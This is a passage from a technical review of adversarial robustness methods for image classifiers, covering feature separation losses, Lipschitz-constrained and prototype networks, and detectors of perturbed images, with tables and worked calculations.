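Adv-DPNP's class separation is close to the 96.4° of a perfect ten-class simplex, and its scatter on perturbed images is a third of that of TRADES. Under AutoAttack, it beats TRADES by 0.18 points, or 18 of the 10,000 test images. TRADES has the second-worst scatter but the second-best robustness. If robustness came from separating perturbed features, such a large change in geometry should have improved it more.

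On CIFAR-100, Adv-DPNP reached 25.39% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 24.98% for plain adversarial training and 25.73% for AT-HE, so the angular margin did help a little there. Adv-DPNP improved clean accuracy more clearly, beating the next best adversarially trained network by 0.85 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.78 on CIFAR-100. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues did not train a version without the repulsion between centres, so this gain could come from any part of the method.

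A small ResNet-18 trained with a recent recipe for plain adversarial training reached 48.20%, slightly more than the much larger triplet network, although the ResNet-18 had lower clean accuracy.

### Removing the direction of the nearest other class

In *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025) try to remove what an image has in common with the nearest image from another class. For each clean or perturbed image in the batch, the method takes the network's output vector z, finds the nearest output vector z* from another class, and subtracts the part of z that points along z*. It then computes the loss on the remainder.

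The usual way to do this is z − (zᵀz*/‖z*‖²) z*. For z = (4, 1) and z* = (1, 3), it gives (3.3, −1.1), which is at right angles to z*. But the formula that Singh and colleagues print is different:

z̃ = z − λ (zᵀz*/‖z‖²) z.

This subtracts a multiple of z from itself, so it shortens the vector without changing its direction. With λ = 1, the example becomes (2.35, 0.59). With the paper's setting, λ = 0.001, it becomes (3.998, 0.9996), so if the code matches the formula, the method removes almost nothing. Consistent with this, varying λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 changed accuracy under PGD by less than a percentage point.

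Singh and colleagues also prove that the step lowers the Lipschitz constant of the last layer. Their proof relies on the same rescaling, which shrinks the gaps between class scores by the same factor as the constant. The protected distance d/(2K) therefore does not change, just as it does not when the features are scaled up.

The method builds on MART and was tested with a ResNet-18. The table shows the percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 8/255. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs. Squeeze training is a recent method that also trains on perturbations that lower the loss.

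| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.63 | 24.60 | 45.96 |
| TRADES | 49.37 | 24.71 | 49.51 |
| MART | 47.49 | 25.13 | 44.98 |
| Squeeze training | 50.50 | 25.61 | 50.54 |
| Projection removal | 49.14 | 26.31 | 48.35 |

Projection removal beat MART everywhere and came first on CIFAR-100, though one of its results there looks wrong because its accuracy was higher under 100-step PGD (32.34%) than under 20-step PGD (31.55%). On CIFAR-10, it came first under 20-step PGD, with 54.82%, but finished behind TRADES under AutoAttack. The same happened with a WideResNet-34-10, where it beat TRADES by 1.75 points under PGD but lost to it by 1.61 under AutoAttack, so a ranking based on PGD alone would again have been misleading.

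Singh and colleagues cite class separation as support. On perturbed CIFAR-100 images, the Fisher ratio was 0.46 with projection removal and 0.13 without it. The ratio more than tripled, while the gain over MART under AutoAttack was 1.2 points.

### Features that classes share

Strict separation could arguably also do harm, because some useful features belong to several classes, as Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) point out in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*. For example, wheels do not distinguish cars from trucks, but they rule out the eight other classes of CIFAR-10. Training with a single correct label penalises the use of such a feature, because wheels on a car also raise the score for "truck".

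The similarity score measures how much a network relies on features shared between classes. Multiplying each feature of an image by its output weight for the correct class gives that feature's contribution to the class's output. Averaging these contributions over a class's perturbed test images gives one vector per class. The score is the sum of the positive cosines between these vectors, taken over all ordered pairs of classes. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, so the score can be at most 90.

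The table follows three networks through 200 epochs of adversarial training. Each cell gives the similarity score and then the robust accuracy.

| Stage of training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 12/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 / 36.9% | 15.6 / 29.8% | 14.4 / 23.8% |
| Most robust epoch | 25.6 / 47.8% | 18.9 / 38.7% | 17.5 / 31.3% |
| Last epoch | 9.0 / 42.5% | 8.7 / 34.1% | 8.4 / 28.1% |

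In every case the two numbers rise and fall together. The late fall in robust accuracy is called robust overfitting. The network keeps improving on perturbed training images while getting worse on perturbed test images. At 8/255 the fall was 5.3 points, more than the triplet loss gained over Madry and colleagues' network, so a comparison between two adversarially trained networks can depend on when each one stopped training.

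Wei and colleagues also analyse a small model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, each pair of classes shares one, and every feature that is present follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The score of a class is w₁ times its own feature plus w₂ times the sum of the two features it shares. They prove that adversarial training sets w₂ to zero once the budget exceeds

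ε₀ = ½ (μ − σ/√π),

but keeps w₁ positive for every budget below μ/2. They also prove that a larger w₂, up to w₁, always makes the correct class more likely to beat any given wrong class under attack. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.36. At a budget of 0.4, training therefore discards the shared features, and the correct class beats a given rival 66% of the time. With w₂ = w₁ it would do so 71% of the time.

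This matters for separation losses because several of them push hardest against the nearest other class, which is presumably the one an image has most in common with. The triplet loss does this with images and Adv-DPNP with centres. But Wei and colleagues did not test a separation loss, and their main evidence is a correlation. They note that the network memorises its training images during the same late phase, which could by itself lower both numbers.

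The similarity score also does not measure how far apart classes lie. Suppose two classes have feature means (1, 1) and (1, −1), with output weights equal to the means. The classes are at right angles, but the contributions are (1, 1) for both, so their similarity is 1. If the means are instead (1, 0) and (0, 1), the classes are still at right angles, but the similarity is 0. So a network could spread its classes widely and still use shared features. Adv-DPNP's centres were almost as far apart as possible, and its robust accuracy did not fall.

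### A new output layer for networks that are already robust

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, leaves the trained network alone and replaces the way it turns features into a class. The new output stage, a hybrid prototype reclassifier, works on a batch of images:

1. The old output layer predicts a class for every image in the batch.
2. The method averages the features of the images predicted to be in each class, which gives a batch centre per class.
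3. A learned linear map mixes each batch centre with a long-run centre, a moving average of the features of that class during training.
4. Each image gets the class whose mixed centre is nearest.

The network's other weights stay frozen, and the new parts need only one or two passes through the training data, using perturbed images.

Wang reasons that when the features move, a distance changes less, in relative terms, than a weighted sum. But this concerns a single score, and a classifier decides by comparing scores. With fixed centres, choosing the nearest one is equivalent to using an ordinary output layer, as in the 2018 Max-Mahalanobis network, with offsets if the centres differ in length. Wang acknowledges that the effect on the overall prediction remains open. He also reports that plain distances improved one CIFAR-100 network by 4.6 points, but he measured this with a cross-entropy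 attack, the kind that failed badly against the Max-Mahalanobis center loss.

The mixed centres are harder to attack than fixed ones, but this has little to do with robustness. A tiny change to an image can flip the old layer's prediction in step 1, which makes the centres jump, and gradients don't capture these jumps. Wang knew that a standard test would overstate the method's robustness, so he designed another one. It runs PGD against two substitute models, the original network and a smooth version that replaces the hard predictions with probabilities, and then tries the resulting images on the real model. It also runs Square Attack on the real model and takes the worst result. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent at 8/255.

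| Network | Clean, before / after | Robust, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 85.3 / 82.8 | 58.0 / 63.6 |
| Cui and colleagues | 92.9 / 91.8 | 67.7 / 69.8 |
| Zekai Wang and colleagues | 93.4 / 92.0 | 71.3 / 72.9 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7 / 91.9 | 74.1 / 76.4 |

The gains on CIFAR-100 were smaller, between 0.4 and 1.8 points. All the reported gains are probably too high. The attacks target the original networks directly but the modified ones only through stand-ins and random search, which alone could account for a point or two. Wang also used 40 attack steps instead of 100 and only a quarter of the test images, so the 2.3-point gain on the best network amounts to about 58 images. Because the centres depend on the batch, an image's predicted class can depend on which other images are tested with it. An image tested alone would be its own batch centre for whatever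 class the old layer predicted.

### Where the best networks got their robustness

The last network in the table, by Bartoldson and colleagues, ranked first for CIFAR-10 on the RobustBench leaderboard when Wang compared it. He measured its robust accuracy at 74.1%, about 30 points above the 44.04% of Madry and colleagues' network. He estimates that his shortened test gives results about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. By comparison, the triplet loss added at most 3.4 points, and Adv-DPNP scored 0.2 points higher than TRADES.

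The 30 points came mainly from more training images and larger networks, with adversarial training as the core method throughout. By 2020, extra images had taken the best network in Croce and Hein's survey to 59.53%. Synthetic images from diffusion models then took Zekai Wang and colleagues to about 71%. Bartoldson and colleagues scaled up both the data and the network, training a WideResNet-94-16 with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Wei and colleagues also credit generated data with some of the progress, and suggest using the relationships between classes to choose more useful images. Whether a separation term would still help at that scale is unknown. Wang wanted to train such a network with his reclassifier from the start, but lacked the computing resources.

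## Separation with a proven limit on the network's sensitivity

Adversarial training leaves the Lipschitz constant K unknown, so the robust accuracy of even the best adversarially trained networks could still fall under a stronger attack. Some researchers instead keep K below a known limit, so that distance between classes does protect the input against small perturbations.

### Prototype classifiers

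Learning vector quantization, a method by Teuvo Kohonen, stores one or more prototypes for each class and gives an input the class of its nearest prototype. Generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ), which Atsushi Sato and Keiji Yamada introduced in 1995, trains the prototypes by gradient descent. If d⁺ is the distance from an input to the nearest prototype of its own class and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class, training lowers

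(d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻),

usually with squared distances. The value is negative when the classification is correct. Like Fisher's ratio, it does not change when all distances grow by the same factor.

Such a classifier has a guaranteed radius of ½(d⁻ − d⁺), the same half-difference used for nearest-centre networks, and computing it takes no attack or search. The guarantee holds because moving the input by r changes each distance by at most r, so the difference between them shrinks by at most 2r. The guaranteed radius can be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. For example, if two prototypes are 10 units apart, a point 3 units along the line between them and 4 units to the side is at distances of 5 and 8.06 from them. Its guaranteed radius is 1.53, but the boundary is 2 units away.

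Prototype classifiers that work directly on pixels do well on handwritten digits but poorly on photographs, where pixel distance is an unreliable guide to class. For CIFAR-10, Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, instead measured perturbations with LPIPS, a distance computed from the inner layers of a trained network. Khan and colleagues report that this classifier reached 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy. But the guarantee covers images that are close in that network's feature space, where a small change to the pixels could still be a large change. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee only for the shallow version of its classifier, while the deep version is the one with high accuracy.

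### From the features back to the image

In April 2026, Khalid and Paaßen, in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, put a GLVQ classifier on top of a deep network and proved when its guarantee carries over to the image. Their theorem extends the reasoning behind d/(2K) to any classifier on the features. If the classifier gives the same answer for every feature vector within ε of φ(x), and the network stretches distances measured from x by at most K, then the whole system gives the same answer for every input within ε/K of x, because the features of such an input move by at most ε. The network may be steeper between other pairs of inputs.

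The prototypes are images, which the network converts to features like any other input. Each starts as a random training image of its class, and training adjusts its pixels. A user can therefore look at the prototype behind a decision.

To keep K small, Khalid and Paaßen add random noise to each training image x to get a neighbour y and penalise the network if the features of the two lie too far apart. In the extended version, by Khan and colleagues, the penalty is

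Σ max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − K²‖x − y‖²),

where K is now a target. The network first trains on cross-entropy plus ten times this penalty. Its weights then stay fixed while the prototypes train. The penalty costs one extra forward pass per batch, far less than adversarial training.

### Why the theorem does not yet cover the trained networks

The theorem holds, but nobody has shown that the trained networks meet its second condition. On CIFAR-10, where the target limit was 0.032, 95% of the sampled pairs exceeded it, and the average stretch was 0.081. On MNIST, 25% of the pairs exceeded the limit. Khan and colleagues therefore say that ε/K is not a certified radius here, and they report no certified accuracies.

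The gap on CIFAR-10 is probably much wider than 0.081 against 0.032 suggests. The network has only 64 features, so near any image at most 64 of the 3,072 independent input directions affect them. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so most of it has no effect. If the network is roughly linear over the length of the noise, it must stretch distances along its steepest direction at least √(3072/64), or about 6.9, times as much as it does for random noise. K would then be at least 0.56 near a typical image, about 17 times the target, and an attacker looks for this steepest direction.

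The table compares GLVQ classifiers on networks trained without and with the penalty. The last two columns give the average L2 perturbation that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed.

| Data set | Clean, without | Clean, with | Perturbation, without | Perturbation, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.82% | 98.09% | 1.57 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.18% | 76.49% | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Imagenette | 76.40% | 67.19% | 0.387 | 0.414 |

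The penalty clearly improved robustness on MNIST. Under PGD with a budget of 0.20, the constrained GLVQ model kept about 53% accuracy, while every unconstrained model fell to nearly zero. Adversarial training reaches about 94% even at a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points and did not change robustness to the Carlini–Wagner attack.

The choice of classifier mattered more than the penalty. GLVQ resisted attacks better than linear classifiers on the same unconstrained features, and a support vector machine gained much less from the penalty than GLVQ did, although the theorem applies equally to both. These results come from attacks with a single random start, without AutoAttack.

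The April results are even weaker evidence. Khalid and Paaßen set the target to 1 and tested only FGSM. In the later experiments, any target above about 0.7 left the penalty close to zero, so it probably hardly constrained the April networks. Khan and colleagues also warn that in early runs with a target of 1 they mistakenly attacked the classification loss and the penalty together, which made the networks look much more robust than they were. They do not say whether the April curves came from those runs.

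### Computing the limit from the weights

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* had already supplied the missing step in 2018 by calculating an upper bound on K from the network's weights, as the product of the layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix, the constant is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. Power iteration estimates it by repeatedly applying the matrix and its transpose to a random vector until the vector turns towards the direction of greatest stretch. Weights change little between training steps, so one iteration per step is enough, which adds about as much computation as one extra image per batch.

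The guarantee uses the gap M between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. If K now limits how far the vector of scores can move, the decision cannot change under any perturbation shorter than

M / (√2 K).

The factor √2 arises because a change of length r in the score vector can lower one score by r/√2 and raise another by the same amount, which narrows the gap between them by √2 r.

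During training, the method adds √2 K c to the score of every wrong class, where c is the radius the designer wants. CosFace uses a similar margin, but this one grows with K. Multiplying all the network's scores by 10 also makes the margin ten times as large, so it doesn't make the margin easier to meet.

On a small network, the median guaranteed radius rose from 0.012 with ordinary training to 1.02 with the new training. Part of the gain came from a tighter bound. For the ordinary network, the calculated K was about 40 times the largest slope that Tsuzuku and colleagues could find, compared with 1.4 times after the new training. The new median radius also exceeded 0.97, the median perturbation that the DeepFool attack needed to fool the ordinary network.

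The method was much less effective on a 16-layer network for classifying house numbers (SVHN). The median guaranteed radius was 0.029, and clean accuracy fell from 98.31% to 96.38%. A modified network trained for c = 0.1 had a median radius above 0.08, but its accuracy was 86%.

### A worked example

Brau and colleagues plot the score gap around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a gap of 10.2, which falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so its K must be at least 10.2 / (√2 × 0.07), or about 103. The other network has K = 1 by design and guarantees a radius of about 0.24 for the same image, so its gap is about 0.24 × √2 = 0.34. That gap is about a thirtieth of the ResNet's, yet the network protects the image against perturbations more than three times as large as the one that fools the ResNet. If the ResNet had K = 1, its gap of 10.2 would guarantee a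 radius of 7.2.

### Networks with K = 1 by construction

Most recent work on such guarantees builds the network from layers that can never increase a distance, so that K is at most 1 whatever the training does. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use four kinds:

- multiplication by orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length
- shifts that move some of the features one position sideways or up and down, so that neighbouring parts of the image mix
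- absolute values, applied to some of the features
- a final pooling step that takes the length of each feature channel over all positions

An ordinary gradient step would make the matrices lose their orthogonality, so Hu and colleagues update each matrix by multiplying it by a very nearly orthogonal one. They correct the small accumulated error once per pass through the data.

Researchers compare such networks by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least ε. With K = 1, a radius of 36/255 requires a score gap of 0.2, so certified accuracy at that radius is the share of images whose correct class scores at least 0.2 above every other class. Separating the classes further raises this share directly.

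The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 at three L2 radii. BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), also uses orthogonal layers, and AOL is a 2022 design with nearly orthogonal ones. The last two networks in the table were also trained on synthetic images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
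|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, synthetic images | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, synthetic images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

No attack within the stated radius can lower these figures, but the radii are small. A perturbation of size 36/255 spread evenly over an image changes each colour value by about two-thirds of a 1/255 step, and one of size 108/255 changes it by about two steps. The usual L∞ budget allows perturbations with an L2 norm four times the largest radius in the table, so these percentages are not comparable with AutoAttack results. Emmanouilidis and colleagues' figures at similar radii are higher, but they rest on an unproven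 estimate of K.

A proof about K also depends on the program that computes K. Power iteration approaches the greatest stretch from below, so stopping early understates K and overstates the radius. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable errors in one widely used certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on most of them. They also note that LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, so its guarantee depends on rounding errors throughout the computation.

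*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* describes randomised smoothing as the main alternative to Lipschitz networks. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The noise limits how fast the vote can change as the image changes, whatever the underlying network. But each prediction takes many runs of the network, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

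### What the limit costs

A network with K = 1 cannot place two images further apart in feature space than they are in input space, whereas an ordinary network can stretch the small differences between a cat and a similar dog until the classes are far apart.

The loss of clean accuracy is largest on difficult data. Without synthetic images, the larger LipNeXt classifies 85.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, while ordinary networks reach 93% to 95%. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters reaches 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, while Kornblith and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 reached 77.0% clean accuracy. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt's best figures are 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified.

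Within one design, a stricter limit lowers clean accuracy. When Khan and colleagues raised the weight of their penalty from 1 to 100, clean accuracy fell only slightly on MNIST (98.47% to 98.08%), but it fell from 78.12% to 67.00% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.36% to 30.69% on Imagenette. Even at a weight of 100, 40% of the CIFAR-10 pairs exceeded the limit. In the table above, AOL has the lowest clean accuracy but the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 among the networks without synthetic images.

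Lai and colleagues attribute this drawback to the network's limited capacity, meaning its ability to fit arbitrary labels. They show that capacity has an upper limit proportional to K, and that a network with less capacity must leave more training images short of any given margin. A loss that demands a large margin on every image therefore wastes capacity on images that already have one. Their loss reduces the contribution of those images, which raised the median certified radius on CIFAR-100 from 0.258 to 0.284.

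Capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because a classifier with K = 1 can get every training image right. For two classes, it can score an image by half the difference between its distances to the nearest training image of each class. This is the GLVQ margin with every training image as a prototype. The classifier fails on new photographs because pixel distance is a poor guide to their class. Finding a function that changes slowly and also works on new images is harder and takes data. Hu and colleagues found that enlarging LipNeXt without extra images raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the larger radii, a sign of overfitting. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy. Larger networks add less at the larger radii. When both were trained with synthetic images, a LipNeXt with more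 than seven times as many parameters as BRONet had 5.5 points higher clean accuracy but only 1.3 points higher certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255.

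## Detecting perturbed images from their place in feature space

Detecting perturbed images is easier than classifying them correctly, because a detector can reject an image without identifying its class. When classes are compact and far apart in feature space, a defender can flag any image whose features fall in the empty space between them. This provably helps when the defender knows the network's Lipschitz constant K. For ordinary networks K is unknown, so detection depends on where attacks move the features.

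Two groups of researchers took opposite approaches to detecting perturbed images, and both reported better detection. One confined each class to a thin region of feature space, while the other deliberately mixed the classes together in the hidden layers.

### Reverse cross-entropy

In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2018), Pang, Du and colleagues looked at the probabilities a network gives to the classes it does not predict. They rescale these to sum to 1 and take the entropy:

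H(x) = −Σ_(i≠ŷ) q_i log q_i, with q_i = p_i / Σ_(j≠ŷ) p_j,

where ŷ is the predicted class. The entropy is highest when all the other classes are equally unlikely. With three classes, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.69, the maximum, while 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 give 0.33.

The triangle of centres at (10, 0), (−5, 8.66) and (−5, −8.66) shows why this could help. Within the first class's region, the other two classes are equally likely along the half-line from the origin through (10, 0). Suppose all clean images of the class lie near this half-line and the defender rejects any image with low entropy over the other two classes. An attacker starting at (10, 0) reaches the nearest boundary after 8.66 units, but one of the other classes is far more likely than the other there, so the entropy is almost zero. An attacker who stays on the half-line has to go 10 units to the origin, where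 each class has probability 1/3, and the defender can easily flag such low confidence too.

Pang and colleagues prove a general version of this argument, but it covers only the nearest point where the class changes. An attacker who continues to (−5, 8.66), 17.3 units from the start, reaches a point that again has maximum entropy and high confidence, but in the wrong class.

To bring clean images close to these half-lines, Pang and colleagues train the network on reversed labels. The correct class has a target probability of zero, and the other L − 1 classes share the rest equally:

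L_R = −(1/(L − 1)) Σ_(i≠y) log p_i.

The trained network gives the correct class the lowest score, so the method flips the sign of every score before the final softmax. Scores of −10, 0 and 0 become 10, 0 and 0. If every output of the reversed network is within α of its target, the flipped output is within α(L − 1)² of the correct label, and the outputs for any two wrong classes differ by at most 2α²(L − 1)². With L = 10 classes and α = 0.001, these limits are 0.081 and 0.00016. The loss therefore evens out the outputs for the wrong classes much faster than it brings the output for the correct class to its target, and it does not require more distance between classes.

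The detector itself is a kernel density score that Feinman and colleagues had proposed in 2017,

KD(x) = (1/N) Σ_i exp(−‖z_i − z‖² / σ²),

where z is the feature vector of the image and the sum runs over the N training examples of the predicted class. If the score is above a threshold, the system returns the predicted class, and otherwise it answers "not sure". Pang and colleagues used a σ² of 3.8 for ordinary networks and 0.38 for their own. If z lies 2 units from every training example, the score is 0.35 with the wider setting and 0.00003 with the narrower one, which only works if clean images sit close together.

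A ResNet-32 trained with reverse cross-entropy misclassified 7.02% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 7.13% after ordinary training, so the loss did not hurt clean accuracy. The table gives detection AUCs on CIFAR-10 in per cent, where 50 is guessing. It covers only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The high-confidence version of the Carlini–Wagner attack keeps changing the image until the network predicts the wrong class with more than 99% confidence.

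| Attack | Ordinary network, confidence | Ordinary network, density | Reverse cross-entropy, density |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.5 | 99.7 | 98.0 |
| BIM | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ILCM | 16.4 | 84.2 | 93.9 |
| JSMA | 99.2 | 85.8 | 95.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.5 | 95.3 | 98.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner, high confidence | 0.0 | 75.4 | 91.8 |

The confidence column roughly indicates where each attack leaves the features. The standard Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the boundary, in the gap between classes, so low confidence is enough to detect it. BIM goes so much further past the boundary that the network was more confident about the attacked images than about the clean ones, hence the AUC of 0. The density score still detects BIM, presumably because the attack pushes the features beyond the wrong class's own examples. The high-confidence Carlini–Wagner attack seems to stop closer to where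 real examples lie. The ordinary network's density score did worst on this attack, and reverse cross-entropy made its largest gain on it.

None of these attacks took the detector into account. Pang and colleagues call such attackers oblivious. They also consider white-box and black-box attackers who know how the detector works.

In the white-box test, the attack was designed to fool the detector as well as the classifier. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, essentially every perturbed image reached at least the median density of the training images. With reverse cross-entropy, 12% of perturbed images stayed below the median. A threshold at the median would therefore reject about half of all clean images and still let 88% of the attacks through. Reverse cross-entropy did much better on MNIST, where 77% of perturbed images stayed below the median, compared with 1% for the ordinary network.

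Pang and colleagues also say that the white-box attack had to add "macroscopic noises" that a person would notice. That is plausible on MNIST, where the root-mean-square change was 31.6 levels on the 0–255 scale. On CIFAR-10 it was 3.9 levels, less than half of what the usual budget allows for every colour value. This is still about three times the 1.26 levels that the attack needed against the ordinary network, but a similar advantage for the same group's Max-Mahalanobis network shrank in the 2019 retest.

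Pang and colleagues ran a black-box test by building perturbations on a ResNet-32 and applying them to a ResNet-56. Fewer than 15% fooled the second network on CIFAR-10. The detection AUC was 84.9 when both networks were trained with reverse cross-entropy and 75.0 when both used ordinary training.

### Mixing the classes instead

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, took the opposite approach. Their loss measures how thoroughly the classes mix, which they call entanglement. For a batch of b examples with features x_i and labels y_i, it is

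ℓ = −(1/b) Σ_i log [ Σ_(j≠i, y_j=y_i) e^(−‖x_i−x_j‖²/T) / Σ_(k≠i) e^(−‖x_i−x_k‖²/T) ].

The fraction is the probability that a randomly picked neighbour of example i belongs to the same class as i, where nearer examples are much more likely to be picked. The temperature T sets how quickly the chance of being picked falls with distance. For four examples at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, with T = 1, the loss is 0.38 if the first two belong to class A and the last two to class B, and 3.38 if the classes alternate.

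Frosst and colleagues use the lowest value of the loss over all temperatures. Scaling up every feature doesn't change this value, because a higher temperature compensates, so the loss is scale-invariant, like Fisher's ratio. Unlike center loss, it also allows a class to form several separate clusters.

Frosst and colleagues minimised cross-entropy plus α times the soft nearest neighbor loss, summed over the hidden layers, with a negative α. This encourages the hidden layers to mix the classes, while cross-entropy still forces them apart at the output. A positive α would separate the classes in the hidden layers too, much as triplet loss does.

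The idea came partly from how ordinary networks behave. In the last block of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the classes became more mixed during most of training in every layer except the final one, which suggests that the earlier layers were finding features that several classes share. Forcing each class into its own cluster too early would discard those features.

The accuracy gains were small. Average test accuracy rose from 98.82% to 99.16% on MNIST, from 90.25% to 91.06% on FashionMNIST, and from 89.71% to 89.90% over 100 runs on CIFAR-10. An automatic search that allowed α to be positive or negative settled on large negative values, which favour mixing.

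For detection, Frosst and colleagues used an existing method, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. For each test image, it finds the training images with the closest features in every hidden layer and counts how many have the label that the network predicts. Comparing that count with the counts for held-out clean images gives the prediction a credibility between 0 and 1. They attacked networks for MNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN with FGSM and BIM at budgets from 0.01 to 0.5. Average credibility followed accuracy more closely in the mixed networks than in the ordinary ones. They show this in plots but give no detection or false-alarm rates.

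Two-dimensional maps of the features suggest a reason. In the first hidden layer of an ordinary FashionMNIST network, perturbed and real images occupied the same area, while in the mixed network the perturbed images were in a separate area. Similarly, an ordinary network trained on house numbers placed CIFAR-10 photographs among its digit classes and labelled them confidently, but the mixed network put them in a separate cluster. These maps do not preserve distances, so they are only suggestive.

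Frosst and colleagues say they do not claim robustness, and their attacks targeted the classifier, not the neighbour count. They offer some evidence that mixing classes is compatible with robustness. The two convolutional layers of an adversarially trained MNIST network scored 2.21 and 1.97 on their loss, compared with 1.39 and 0.75 for an ordinary network. But they computed these scores at a fixed temperature of 100. If all the features lie close together relative to that temperature, every other example is about equally likely to be the neighbour, and the loss is about log 10 = 2.3 however the classes are arranged. The higher scores could therefore reflect only smaller feature values.

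### Where each method leaves a perturbed image

The two results conflict only if detection works because of the distance between classes. Detection requires perturbed images to fall where clean images with the same predicted class are rare, and there are several ways to achieve that.

Reverse cross-entropy shrinks the region that clean images occupy in the last hidden layer. An attack that stops soon after crossing the decision boundary misses this thin region, and so does one that overshoots it. Mixing the classes in the earlier layers changes which neighbours a perturbed image has there. An ordinary network already groups each class together in those layers, so a perturbed image can end up surrounded by examples of the wrong class, whose labels match the wrong prediction. When the classes are mixed, there is no such cluster for it to join, so few of its neighbours have the predicted label.

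The methods do differ in the last hidden layer, where one tightens the classes and the other mixes them. But neither group measured how detection changes with the distance between class means. A direct test would vary that distance while keeping the within-class spread, the architecture and the attack the same. The triplet loss results don't provide this test either, because the loss raised detection AUC on CIFAR-10 while barely changing how far perturbed images lay from the wrong class.

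The gap between classes helps detect only perturbed images whose features land in it. The ordinary PGD attack that Su and colleagues ran on collapsed networks often moved features past the gap, most of the way to another corner of the simplex, even though there was no detector to evade.

### The Mahalanobis detector

The best-known detector of this kind uses the statistical model behind linear discriminant analysis. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assume that the features of each class in an already trained network follow a normal distribution, with a separate mean for each class but one covariance matrix for all. They estimate the class means μ_c and the shared covariance Σ, the average within-class scatter, from the training images. The score of a new image is

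M(x) = max over c of −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

which is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. A low score marks the image as suspicious.

The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ makes the score very sensitive in directions where clean images hardly vary. If the standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a displacement of 1 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction and 100 in the second. The score also falls as features move away from all the class means, whereas softmax confidence can keep rising as they move away from the decision boundary.

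Lee and colleagues improved the basic score in two ways. They shifted each test image slightly in the direction that raises its score, which separates normal and abnormal images better, and they combined the scores from several layers. A small logistic regression trained on clean and attacked images sets the weight of each layer. The table gives AUCs in per cent for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. For the last column, they trained the layer weights only on FGSM images.

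| Attack | Kernel density and confidence | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.21 | 99.94 | 99.94 |
| BIM | 82.28 | 99.57 | 98.91 |
| DeepFool | 81.07 | 91.57 | 78.06 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 55.93 | 95.84 | 93.90 |

Kernel density detection scored 55.93 under the Carlini–Wagner attack here and 95.3 in Pang and colleagues' test. The two tests used different networks and settings, and the gap suggests that detection figures from different papers should not be compared directly.

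Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, asked why the score works even though real features don't share one covariance matrix. They split the 512 feature directions of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 by how much the features varied along them. A classifier using only the nine directions with the most variance reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512, while one using only the other 503 reached 20.5%. These nine directions are probably close to the nine that Fisher's method finds for ten classes.

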